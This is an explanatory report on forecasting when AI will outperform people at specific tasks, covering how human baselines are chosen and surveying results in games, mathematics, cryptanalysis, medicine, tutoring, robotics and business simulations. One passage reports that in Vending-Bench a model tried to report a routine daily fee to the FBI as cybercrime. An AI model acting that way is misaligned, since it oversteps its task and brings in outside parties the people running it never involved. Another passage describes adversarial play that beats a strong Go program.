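# Will AI Surpass People at a Given Task Within 24 Months? Track Record, Base Rates and the Limits of Extrapolation

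## What the claim means and how human performance is measured

Forecasts about artificial intelligence often claim that AI will do a particular task better than any person within two years. Most of these forecasts rest on extrapolation. The forecaster plots the scores of successive AI systems on a test, draws a line through the points and reads off when the line will cross the score of human experts. Another method is to calculate the share of comparable past cases in which AI overtook people within two years. This share is a base rate, and the cases are its reference class. Both methods need a claim precise enough for people to agree, when the two years are up, on whether it came true.

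### From a slogan to a checkable claim

The first problem with the claim "AI will be superhuman at law in two years" is that law is not a task. A task is a piece of work with a start, an end and some way to judge the result. A lawyer's job consists of many tasks, and AI is far better at some than at others. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) found that on Indian law exams, the leading models of the time met or beat the usual pass marks on multiple-choice papers, but none matched the top human candidate in long-form writing. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on when lawyers and courts should rely on legal AI, recommends dividing legal work into fine-grained tasks before measuring anything. It also warns that for most legal work, no public benchmark reflects the mix of matters lawyers handle.

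Anyone making the claim must also specify which people the AI has to beat. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it put the model at the 90th percentile on the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. One Useful Thing's *Superhuman?* reports that a researcher's reanalysis put GPT-4 at the 69th percentile of everyone who took the exam and the 48th percentile of those who passed. The drop from 90 to 69 came from fixing faults in the original comparison. Leaving out the people who failed alone accounted for the further drop to 48, which moved GPT-4 from well above the average candidate to slightly below the average new lawyer.

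The required success rate matters as much. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, has a benchmark of long, realistic legal assignments. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of them in an October 2026 evaluation. By that result, AI can do this work if the claim requires passing one assignment in four, but not if it requires four in five.

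Test conditions and cost should be reported together, because a larger budget allows more attempts. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, describes a version of o1 that was given extra training in programming and tested on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. With the 50 submissions per problem that the rules allow, it scored 213 points, placing it at the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, which is above the gold-medal threshold but was not achieved under the contest's rules.

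With all of this fixed, and a calendar date in place of "two years", the slogan might become:

> By 31 December 2028, an AI system on general sale will review commercial leases of 30 to 60 pages against a client's written instructions and return a marked-up draft. The test will use 100 leases that the system has not seen. For each lease, three senior property lawyers, who do not know who wrote which draft, will compare the AI's draft with the best of five drafts by specialists with at least ten years' practice. They will prefer the AI's draft in at least 80 cases. The AI and the specialists will have the same documents and eight-hour limit. The AI will submit one draft of each lease, without human help, for less than $200.

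The particular numbers are arbitrary, but it matters that the forecaster picks them beforehand. Someone who believed the slogan may object that reviewing leases is only part of law, which is true. The forecaster can respond by writing a second claim about trial strategy and a third about negotiating a merger, then asking whether the person still believes all three.

### The basic terms

The 100 leases and the rule for judging drafts together form a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. The specialists' result on it, under stated conditions, is a *human baseline*. An AI whose score equals a stated human baseline has reached *parity* with it. *Superhuman* here means better than the best human performers at the task, unless a claim names another group. Many writers use the word more loosely, as One Useful Thing did for AI that beats most people,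 or most experts. A task is *automated*, regardless of test scores, when AI does it in ordinary practice and no person does the work or redoes it afterwards.

A *verifiable task* is one whose result anyone can check quickly, cheaply and reliably, such as writing a proof that a computer can check or a program that has to pass a set of tests. The quality of a *judgement task*, such as reviewing a lease, has to be assessed by experts or revealed by later events, for instance when a careless clause ends up in court six years later. Scoring judgement tasks is slow and contentious. *From Process to Evidence* describes human judgement as the most reliable way to grade open-ended legal work and also the least scalable. Even the answer key can be doubtful. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) had people re-label a set of common benchmarks that gave each item a single "correct"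 answer, and found that people often disagreed with the official label.

Two measures are meant to summarise progress across many tasks. The *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which an AI succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. The *doubling time* is the number of months the horizon takes to double. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the time horizon from over a hundred tasks, mostly in software.

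The research group Epoch AI maintains the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. According to Epoch AI, the difference between two models' ECI values is meaningful, but a single value is not.

### Beating a test, doing the work, taking it over

Arguments about whether AI has overtaken lawyers or programmers often involve three separate claims: that AI beats people on a test, that it does the work as well as people in practice, and that it has taken over the work. Evidence for one of these claims is fairly weak evidence for the other two.

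The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published an estimate that leading models had surpassed "domain experts" in 2025 on technical and scientific benchmarks. A reader replied that this clearly wasn't true, because domain experts are still employable. The lab answered that real experts, with limited time, had taken these tests and done worse than the models. Both had a point, because the lab was talking about test scores and the reader was talking about jobs.

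METR gives three reasons why even an 8-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. First, its human times come from people new to the project, comparable to a freelancer or a new hire, and an experienced employee would work faster. Second, its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Third, most jobs involve dealing with other people and producing results that no program can score. When METR scored results as a whole instead of by automatic checks, the performance of AI agents dropped substantially.

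In law, the evidence differs for each of the three statements. GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023. More than three years later, the best model fully passes about a quarter of Harvey's assignments, which are much closer to practice than an exam but still not real legal work. To look for takeover, Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that makes other legal benchmarks, checked whether businesses had started to bring legal work in-house. They found no clear shift after 2022. In 2024, 29.0% of privately employed lawyers worked outside the legal-services industry, compared with 28.7% in 2019.

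In the federal courts, by contrast, 16.8% of cases not brought by prisoners had a party without a lawyer in fiscal 2025, after nearly two decades in which the share stayed between 9.5% and 12.1%. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the share rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions in the same districts, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier upward trend. The rise was especially large in several kinds of case that need a lot of drafting, which fits the idea that AI has made it easier to go without a lawyer. Some of these people might otherwise have hired one, and others might never have sued.

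If AI is the cause, it only had to be cheap and available to take on some legal drafting, and did not have to write as well as a good lawyer. So AI can take over a task before it performs as well as people do, and reaching that level does not guarantee that it will take over.

### How the choice of people moves the date

We can't date even the narrowest of the three statements, that AI beats people on a test, without specifying which people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cautions that human baselines can suggest a standard human capability, when people differ enormously. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample is a sensible baseline for a question about people in general, but a poor one for lease review.

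GPQA is a test of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists to be hard to answer with a search engine. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts got 34% right despite having web access and spending more than half an hour per question on average. Most AI developers report results on GPQA Diamond, the 198 hardest questions. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's table of baselines lists two expert scores for Diamond, 81.2% for the experts in the original GPQA study and 69.7% for PhD-level experts whom OpenAI recruited later.

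Part of the gap may come from how the Diamond questions were selected. *Sanity Checks* explains that a question qualified if both of its expert validators had answered it correctly and most non-experts had not. This filter favours those validators over OpenAI's recruits, whose answers played no part in the selection. It must have had exceptions, because otherwise the validators would have scored 100%.

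AI passed both baselines in 2024. On 12 September, OpenAI announced that o1 had scored 77.3% and was the first model to surpass the experts OpenAI had recruited. On 20 December, OpenAI showed a chart in which o1's successor, o3, scored 87.7%, above the higher baseline of 81.2%; the programmer Simon Willison recorded the result in his live notes. A forecaster who accepts only outside tests could reasonably date the passing of both baselines to 2025. In Epoch AI's own runs of that year's models, GPT-5 scored 84.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 84.8% and Grok 4 87%. The standard errors were 2 to 2.6 points, so only Grok 4 was clearly above 81.2%.

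Three months is a small difference because scores were rising quickly. The delay between passing a lower baseline and a higher one is the gap between them divided by how fast scores rise. OpenAI's best score rose by about ten points between September and December 2024, so a gap of 11.5 points added little time. If scores had been rising by half a point a month, the same gap would have moved the date by 23 months, nearly the whole length of a two-year forecast.

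Publishers still disagree on the human baseline for GPQA Diamond. OpenAI quotes 70%, from experts it recruited. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, plots the best AI score as a percentage of the human baseline, which it sets at 81.2% for GPQA Diamond, as R&D World reports. By that measure, o1's score of 77.3% is 95% of human performance, but it would be 111% with OpenAI's baseline. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page gives 65% as the expert score on the 198 Diamond questions, but experts got that score on the full set of 448.

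The dispute no longer matters for current models. The same page lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Vals AI has stopped running *GPQA Diamond* on new models because of *saturation*, which means scores are so near the top that the benchmark no longer separates strong systems.

The gap is much wider on MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. To get a rough idea of human performance, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had one hour and had to calculate by hand (*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, 2021). A computer science doctoral student who does not especially like mathematics got 8 right, or 40%. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18, or 90%, and missed the other two because of arithmetic errors. The remaining four got 13, 14, 15 and 18.

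Each score comes from one person who took a short test. With only 20 problems, the 95% confidence interval for the doctoral student's score runs from roughly 19% to 64%. The medallist's 90% reflects the one-hour limit as much as mathematical ability, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that experts could in theory score 100% given enough time.

Whether AI passed the doctoral student in 2022 or 2023 depends on the scoring rule. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google's model Minerva scored 33.6% when it gave one answer per problem, and 50.3% when it gave 64 and the most common one counted. The student did not get 64 tries, and if the models don't either, AI passed the student in 2023, when GPT-4 scored 52.9% and Google's Gemini Ultra 53.2%, according to *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on Google's models.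 AI did not pass the medallist's 90% until September 2024, when OpenAI reported 94.8% for o1. *HARP* (2024) notes that this score comes from a 500-problem subset.

Scoring rules can also make a benchmark harder for AI. In its version of Harvey's legal benchmark, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination (an important statement that the source documents do not support), even if the work meets every criterion.

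The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has tried to put human groups and AI models on one scale, using a method close to that of the ECI. On technical and scientific tests, it estimates that AI passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025, and it forecasts that AI will pass top performers around October 2027. The choice of human group alone therefore moves the date by about five years. However, the estimates rest on very little data, with only two to four scores for most groups. The "skilled generalist" score on MATH's hardest level is that one doctoral student's result on problems of all levels. When the lab included common-sense tests, average people ranked above domain experts, largely because the two groups had taken different tests.

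### What is wrong with most human baselines

Using one reluctant student to represent a whole group of people is an extreme case of a common fault. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's summary, a paper by Wei and colleagues for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) argued that existing human baselines are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support solid comparisons between people and AI.

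*HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and only one of those stated how much time participants were given. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1, a well-known set of visual puzzles, had no official human score obtained under consistent conditions. Two people had scored 97% and 98% in early testing, and outside studies of the public puzzles differed in participants, motivation, time limits and interface.

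Wei and colleagues offer a checklist for doing better. A separate reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), covers tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, and its questions about human baselines suit almost any field. It asks a developer to state:

- how many people took the test, what qualifications they had and how the developer recruited them;
- how they scored, with a reason if the summary figure is neither an average nor the measure used for the model;
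- the conditions of the human test, including the resources that people could use;
- any differences between the human test and the AI test;
- where no human baseline exists, why one would be unsuitable or impractical, and what other point of reference replaces it.

A forecast should state the time limit and the number of attempts separately, because they made such a large difference to the results on MATH and at the programming olympiad.

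Much of the poor practice is due to the amount of expert time required. The lease test described earlier would need 500 expert drafts, which could take specialists up to 4,000 hours, before any could be compared with the AI's. Verifiable tasks require less expert time because a program can do the marking. As a result, the data are thinnest for judgement tasks, where forecasters need them most.

*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems plan and interpret research experiments, is a serious attempt to measure human performance. It drew on 24 people with directly relevant research experience. Each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field and to write a short review before starting. At least two of them attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI model to write the code. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, since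 those were the skills being tested. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. This comes close to what "superhuman" should mean, but the best of two attempts is a lower bar than the best of twenty, since adding experts can only raise the baseline or leave it unchanged.

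## Which tasks AI does better than people today, and which it does not

Few comparisons between AI and people are as careful as TasteVal's. Some test AI against world champions, and others against students who had never used the software in question. The table below still gives forecasters a starting point, because they need to know current performance to extrapolate two years ahead.

A task counts as "above the best humans" if AI beat the best people who played against it or took the same test. It counts as "around expert level" if AI ties with the best people, if it beats typical experts or ordinary test-takers but perhaps not the best, or if the evidence is mixed. Each verdict applies to the date in its row. A "below experts" verdict from 2024 or 2025 may no longer be true, since the models tested are several generations old.

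| Task | AI result | Human comparison | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Deep Blue won a match 3½–2½ | World champion Garry Kasparov | 1997 | Above the best humans |
| Go | AlphaGo won a match 3–0 | Top-ranked player Ke Jie | 2017 | Above the best humans |
| Six-player no-limit poker | Pluribus won decisively | Professional players | 2019 | Above the best humans |
| Drone racing | Swift won 15 of 25 races | Three champion pilots | 2023 | Above the best humans |
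| University programming contest (ICPC) | 12 of 12 problems | Best team: 11 | 2025 | Above the best humans |
| Programming olympiad (IOI) | 535.4 of 600 points | Best contestant: 498.27 | 2026 | Above the best humans |
| Proving well-known open conjectures | 88 of the top 300 problems, some with human help | 7 by people alone | 2026 | Above the best humans |
| Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 42 of 42 points | Seven contestants: 42 | July 2026 | Around expert level |
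| Breaking cryptographic schemes | Attack on HAWK, with one researcher | Two years of expert review had missed it | July 2026 | Around expert level |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 96.3% | Experts: 81.2% | 2026 | Around expert level |
| Sorting photographs into categories | 3.6% errors | 5.1% errors | 2015 | Around expert level |
| Unfamiliar puzzle games (ARC-AGI-3) | Fewer actions on 96% of levels | Median of people tested | 2026 | Around expert level |
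| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 75% | Students: 72.4% | 2026 | Around expert level |
| Diagnosis from written cases | 85.5% | General doctors: 20% | 2025 | Around expert level |
| Short literary passages | Trained readers preferred AI after extra training | Writers from leading graduate programmes | 2025 | Around expert level |
| Forecasting world events | Error score 0.101 | Superforecasters: 0.081 | October 2025 | Below experts |
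| Literary translation | Lost most comparisons | Published human translations | 2024 | Below experts |
| Household chores, simulated | 26% with partial credit | People steering the same robot did all the chores | 2025 | Below experts |
| Running a simulated business for a year | $5,478 | Estimate for a good operator: $63,000 | November 2025 | Below experts |
| Tutoring | Effects from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations | Average for human tutoring: +0.37 | 2026 | Below experts |

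### Games and contests

Chess and Go are the least disputed cases, because programs have beaten the best player in the world at each. Yet an AI that can beat every professional Go player in ordinary play can still make mistakes that a good club player would avoid. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mostly by getting it to lose large groups of stones that formed a ring. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the research team, learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

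Poker also involves hidden cards and bluffing. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an older review of five fields, reports that the program Libratus beat four professionals by a high margin in 2017, and that Pluribus did the same in the six-player game two years later. Pluribus varied its play, which made it hard to predict.

The programming results are much more recent. At the 2025 world final of the ICPC, the leading contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models that attempted the 2026 problems from the programming olympiad for school students, under the same limits on time,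 internet access and submissions as the contestants. It scored 535.4 points, compared with 498.27 for the best contestant and 361.12 for a gold medal.

This comparison is fairer than the 2024 one with OpenAI's o1, which needed 10,000 submissions per problem to reach gold. However, much of the new system's strength still comes from repeated attempts. On the 2025 problems, a small model in the same family scored 130 points before special training and 291 after. It reached 468 when it could also write, test and refine many solutions. The 2026 entry was tuned for this one competition, so its score is weak evidence about programming in general.

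AI matched the best contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. The contest has six problems that require full proofs and are worth 42 points in total. The best AI systems scored 35 in 2025, according to *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). In 2026, a model from RedNote, the Chinese social media company also known as Xiaohongshu, scored 42. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (Digital Journal, 2026) reported that Huawei also scored 42.

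Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) adds that the companies received the problems only after the human exam, that the rules banned human help, and that RedNote's answers went to the olympiad's organisers for marking. An investor then gave the problems to four other leading models and said that all four scored 42, the maximum.

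Nobody can score 43, so this test can no longer show whether AI is better than those seven teenagers. Other evidence settles the matter.

### Open problems in mathematics

In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* still described answers to Paul Erdős's problems as AI's greatest mathematical successes. Erdős left hundreds of questions, many of which can be stated in a line or two. A sceptic could think AI was good at an unusual kind of puzzle.

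Results released in the autumn refuted that view. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems across most broad areas of mathematics. One paper concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the relevant zeros lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. Until October, no one had excluded zeros from any strip of constant width beside that line. The paper excludes all zeros with a real part above 7/8. Tim Santens, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought such a result "complete science fiction". Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

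A count of resolved problems is a better guide to how much of mathematics is within reach than individual triumphs are. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked which had been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four.

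djbinder is Damon Binder, who researches AI risk at the funder Coefficient Giving. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) passes on Binder's figures for the top 300. There, 95 problems were resolved in 2026, 88 of them by AI or by people working with it and seven by people alone.

Counting mentions is an imperfect way to measure a problem's depth. A conjecture may appear in many papers because it is famous or because other results assume it, and some deep questions are too new to have been mentioned much. But the method has the advantage that nobody chose the problems after seeing which ones AI had solved. The solved share is about a third in both the top 100 and the top 300, so there is no sign that AI has been solving obscure problems while the prominent ones remain open.

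A different ranking gives broadly similar results. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models judge which of two matters more, using criteria such as centrality within a field and reach across fields. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release addressed 90 of those 500. This ranking has its own weakness, because AI models did the judging, but the two lists are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

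Counterexamples, where one lucky object refutes a general claim, were a minority of AI's results, contrary to another suspicion. djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share was 21% in OpenAI's release.

Measuring AI's success rate also requires counting its failures. When OpenAI published ten proofs in the summer, each produced with less than $2,000 of computing, Willison remarked that it had not said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without solving them. In October, OpenAI reported that it had posed about 4,000 problems, and it released results on 372 (9%). It counted 63% of those 372 as fully solved, or roughly 6% of the problems posed, and had settled special cases for another 27%. Leech and colleagues note that three proofs had to be withdrawn and 14 repaired,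 and add that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics.

The 6% success rate was on problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, and no group of people has ever solved that share of such a list in one go. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000.

GPT-5.6 Pro solved two problems, each at the first attempt, on which the mathematician Timothy Gowers had spent considerable time, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Gowers won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with known answers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

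The verdict "above the best humans" applies only to proving or refuting conjectures that someone has already stated. Mathematicians also decide which conjectures are worth stating, build theories around them and explain them to each other. Those tasks require judgement, and the count of solved problems doesn't measure them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expects that people could do many new things with the ideas in those 372 solutions, some of them practical, if and when they understood them.

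Even so, these proofs involve more than brute force. The mathematician Roman Sauer called OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" deeply creative. He found that both use his favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field.

### Cryptanalysis

Attacks on cryptographic schemes, like proofs of theorems, are hard to find and easy to check. Experts had spent two years reviewing HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard that was designed to resist attack by quantum computers. In July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength, as Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). For a key with 128 bits of strength, this would cut the number of steps an attacker needs from about 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴. HAWK's designers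 withdrew it the next day.

The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. The researcher had to keep pushing the model, and Willison quotes a prompt that reads "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit".

The model beat everyone who had looked at HAWK, but this doesn't show that AI is better than the best cryptanalysts, because people have had spectacular successes of this kind too. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a finalist in an earlier round of the same standards process, and called the paper *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*. The model had a researcher's help with its one success, and nobody has published a count of its failures, so the evidence supports "around expert level" and not much more.

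### Where the results conflict

GPQA Diamond and photograph sorting are in the middle group because the human figure describes typical rather than the best human performance. On ImageNet, the standard test of sorting photographs, the usual human error rate is 5.1%, and Microsoft's system got below it in 2015. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that people's mistakes came mostly from fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog. A dog-show judge would make far fewer of these mistakes, so specialists might still beat the software on their own subjects.

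The human baseline on OSWorld, a test of everyday desktop computer tasks, has a similar flaw because it came from computer science students who had not used the software before. GPT-5.4 scored 75% in March 2026, above the students' 72.4%, but that doesn't show it would beat an experienced office worker.

The blog post *GPT-5.4 beat human performance on desktop tasks and missed a question* describes a failure that such a score can hide. Asked to move a company's customer data to a new database, the model produced 278 customer records where about 176 were expected. It let in entries such as "Mickey Mouse" and never checked whether the result made sense. This is one anecdote about an older model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on a successor test, OSWorld 2.0, at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks are different, so the students'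 72.4% doesn't show how well people would do on them.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gap between AI and doctors. The study turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises, in which the doctor or the AI began with a short description of the patient, asked questions, ordered tests and committed to a diagnosis. Microsoft's system correctly diagnosed up to 85.5% of the cases, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20%.

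The doctors were generalists working without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, and the cases were chosen for being unusual. In practice, they would have referred many of these patients to a specialist. The cases also included no healthy patients, so the exercise did not test whether the AI would wrongly diagnose rare diseases in people with a cold.

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne et al., 2025) tested AI diagnosis in conditions closer to ordinary use. Nearly 1,300 members of the public read a medical scenario and tried to work out what was wrong. Language models given the full scenario identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. The two studies are compatible, because AI is very good at diagnosing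 a well-described case, but patients don't describe their symptoms the way a medical journal does.

In October 2025, superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy, predicted world events better than the best language model on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. After an adjustment for question difficulty, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the model 0.101. These are Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. Giving 80% to an event that then occurs scores 0.04. The human baseline is unusually good in this field because researchers have spent years identifying superforecasters.

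In the same year, a system by the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer cup run by the forecasting site Metaculus, ahead of most human entrants. AI was already better at forecasting than most keen amateurs, while the best people kept a modest lead. Given the pace of progress over the past year, that lead may well be gone.

Whether AI matches people at literary translation depends on how quality is measured. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2024) compared published translations with the output of leading models. Professional translators who rated the passages on a scale preferred the human version about 94% of the time, and students who picked the best and worst versions preferred it about 82% of the time. When students counted errors with the standard checklist for commercial translation, the human version won only about 42% of the comparisons.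 An error count doesn't measure rhythm, voice or wit, so the professionals' ratings are the better guide for novels, though the error count may be all that matters for an instruction manual.

In one study of creative writing, extra training reversed expert readers' preference for human work over AI's. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) had AI models and graduates and students of leading writing programmes imitate famous authors in passages of up to 450 words. With ordinary prompting, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, and the odds that they would choose the AI's for quality were only about 0.13 times the odds for the human's. After ChatGPT was given extra training on each author's complete works, the experts leaned towards the AI on quality and strongly favoured it for faithfulness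 to the author's style.

Testing only the off-the-shelf models would have led to the firm conclusion that AI writes fiction worse than experts do. But writing 450 words in a borrowed style is a small part of what a novelist does, and the study provides no evidence about whether AI or an expert would write the better novel.

### Robots, businesses and classrooms

AI lags behind people most clearly in robotics, where it trails even people with no special expertise. In 2025 Stanford researchers ran the BEHAVIOR Challenge, with 50 household chores in a realistic simulation. The organisers supplied 10,000 demonstrations by people who steered the same simulated robot through the chores. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the winning system, which scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished chores. The human operators worked with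 the same clumsy body, so the robot's hardware can't explain the gap.

Running a business over months is harder to classify. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates a vending machine business in which each model starts with $500 and has to email suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, while the only human who tried it finished with $844 after five hours. Taken literally, this result means AI was already superhuman at the task in early 2025.

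That comparison isn't reliable, partly because the baseline was a single person. Every model also had runs that collapsed, in which it misremembered deliveries or got stuck in strange loops. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried in one run to report the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime, and its worst run ended with less money than it started with.

The makers, Andon Labs, released a harder version in November 2025 that simulates a full year. Gemini 3 Pro led at launch with $5,478, again starting with $500. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000, but no person had played through the year. The verdict "below experts" is probably right for those models, but it rests on that estimate, and later models have done better.

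In 2026, three randomised trials of AI tutors produced three different results. In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of lessons in which teachers used Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) equates this gain to more than a year of typical progress. Stronger students gained the most.

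In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 Tennessee middle schools that used the learning site Khan Academy. Students with access to its AI tutor seldom used it, and they made small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared sections of the same course at an American university and report that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. That would move a median student down to about the 36th percentile.

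A simple possible explanation for the differences between the trials is that the tutor helps when someone makes sure students use it to learn. A teacher led the sessions in Sierra Leone, while students in Tennessee were free to ignore the tutor and did so. But three trials in such different settings can't establish this, and the Sierra Leone result comes from the company that makes the tutor.

None of the three trials compared an AI with a good human tutor, which the claim "better than teachers" would require. The nearest substitute is the average from *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2020), which pooled 96 randomised trials of tutoring by people and found a mean gain of 0.37 standard deviations. The best of the AI trials found a smaller gain, but it lasted only eight weeks, so "below experts" is a tentative verdict.

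### What the groups have in common

The seven tasks in the top group share several features. A program or a referee can check the result quickly. Developers can generate huge amounts of practice, because a chess program can play itself repeatedly and a programming problem comes with tests. The instructions contain everything the AI needs, and nearly all the work happens inside a computer.

Tasks in the bottom group lack at least one of these, and usually more. Forecasts can be checked, but only after weeks or months, so practice is slow. Tutoring happens in a classroom, where much of the context is missing from any prompt, and its results aren't known until the end of term.

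Drone racing is an exception to the pattern because it takes place in the physical world. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann et al., 2023) reports that a drone called Swift raced three human champions on a real track and won 15 of 25 races. Swift had learned mostly in simulation, where crashes did no damage, with a little real flight data used to correct the simulator. Digital form thus seems to matter mainly because it makes practice and checking easy. Where a good simulator exists, AI can overtake people at a physical task as it did at chess, but handling laundry is much harder to simulate than flight.

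ARC-AGI-3 is a different kind of exception to the pattern that AI does best when it has self-contained instructions and practice data. It is a set of abstract, turn-based games that come without instructions and are designed to be unlike anything seen before. The player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. Yet on 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

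Some of this success came from the test setup, which let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next and compress its notes when they grew long. The successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on a setup of that kind and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Even 70.3% is a high score for games that come without instructions. A forecaster who had assumed that AI needs clear instructions would have been badly wrong about these games.

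The four features make AI more likely to succeed but don't guarantee it. The BEHAVIOR chores ran entirely on computers, with automatic scoring and 10,000 demonstrations, yet the best system scored only 26%. AutomationBench, made by the software company Zapier, tests AI on automating office work. GPT-6 Astra set its record with 41.4%, up from 28.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench*. There is no human score for comparison, so 41.4% might even be better than most office workers would do, but it is far below the near-perfect scores on FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond.

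Part of the pattern may also come from how tasks are measured, because AI is compared with people least often on tasks that are slow to check. The latest comparison for those tasks is often a year or two old, as it is for literary translation, and AI may have caught up since. The bottom rows of the table therefore mix tasks that AI does badly with tasks that nobody has measured lately, and a forecaster who assumes that AI does all of them badly will set some dates too late.

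## How long AI has taken to pass human performance

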